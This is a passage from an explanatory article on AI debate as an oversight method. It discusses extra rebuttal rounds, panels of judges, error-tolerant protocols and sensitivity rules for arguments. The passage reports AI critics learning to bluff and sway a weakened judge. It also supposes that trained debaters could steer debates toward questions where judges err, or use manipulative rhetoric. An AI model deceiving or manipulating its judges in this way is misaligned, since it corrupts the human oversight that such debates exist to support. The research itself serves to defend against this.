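A gentler response to a swing is to let the debate continue. Michael and colleagues suggested adding a round when a judge is about to end the debate right after changing sides. The extra round gives the other debater a chance to expose a trick if one caused the swing, and adds only a little time if the cause was an honest rebuttal.

Evidence from AI judges suggests that rebuttals help only in some cases. In the three successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from letting the solver answer the critic when they used their usual judge.

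They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. Critics learned to bluff, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply, the judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and no reply. So an extra round may be most useful when the judge can't check claims alone. Human judges are often in that position, but nobody has tested the rule on them.

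Extra rounds would also provide data on whether judges overreact. After a swing of 0.4, an ideal judge's next change should still average zero. If real judges move back by 0.1 on average, they are overreacting, although random reporting errors would account for part of the reversal.

### More judges

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' answers after the experiment and counted votes. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges were about 59% accurate after a debate.

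Panels of AI judges gained less. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

Using several judges would also make swings easier to interpret. If only one judge's belief swings after a speech, the cause probably lies with that judge. If all of them swing, something in the speech moved them, though that could be a good argument rather than manipulation. Averaging five judges' credences also reduces the excess movement expected from independent reporting errors. With errors of 0.1, it falls from 0.02 per speech to 0.004.

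The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists pooling judges' answers by confidence as an open research question. It also calls for experiments on how small changes to a debate affect human judges. Such experiments could test for rhetoric more directly than belief swings do. If two groups of judges read the same argument in different words and reach different verdicts, the wording must have moved at least one group.

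### Tolerating some mistakes

Overseers could also accept that judges will sometimes be wrong and design the debate so that a few errors don't decide it. In Irving's proposal for UK AISI, for example, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to a small share of questions, called ε. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any share of that size. She therefore can't rely on one doubtful judgement, but she can succeed with several independent lines of support.

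It is hard to decide which questions to count when estimating the share that judges answer correctly. If judges are wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, trained debaters might steer most debates into that 1%. Overseers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters actually raise. They can observe those questions, but they still have to assume that judges answer most of them correctly.

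Choosing ε is also hard without known answers. One suggestion in the discussion below the proposal is to estimate the error rate by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers, then lower it slightly. An audit of belief swings might help by identifying types of question on which judges follow the speaker.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) considers a related way to protect a result from human error, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But their errors may not be independent, because the same manipulative argument could mislead all three.

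*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) restricts the arguments instead. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. If she says that 66 papers do, but in fact fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 must be incorrect or not support the claim. Bob has about a 26% chance of finding one by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance after ten random checks.

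If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Li and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question.

A large swing can be a sign of the same fragility, since the judge's view may have rested on a single point. Bob's objection addresses that weakness without anyone measuring the judge's beliefs. But the rule excludes some sound arguments. The forty-step calculation for the footbridge could be correct and still fail a strict limit, because an error in any one step could make its conclusion wrong.
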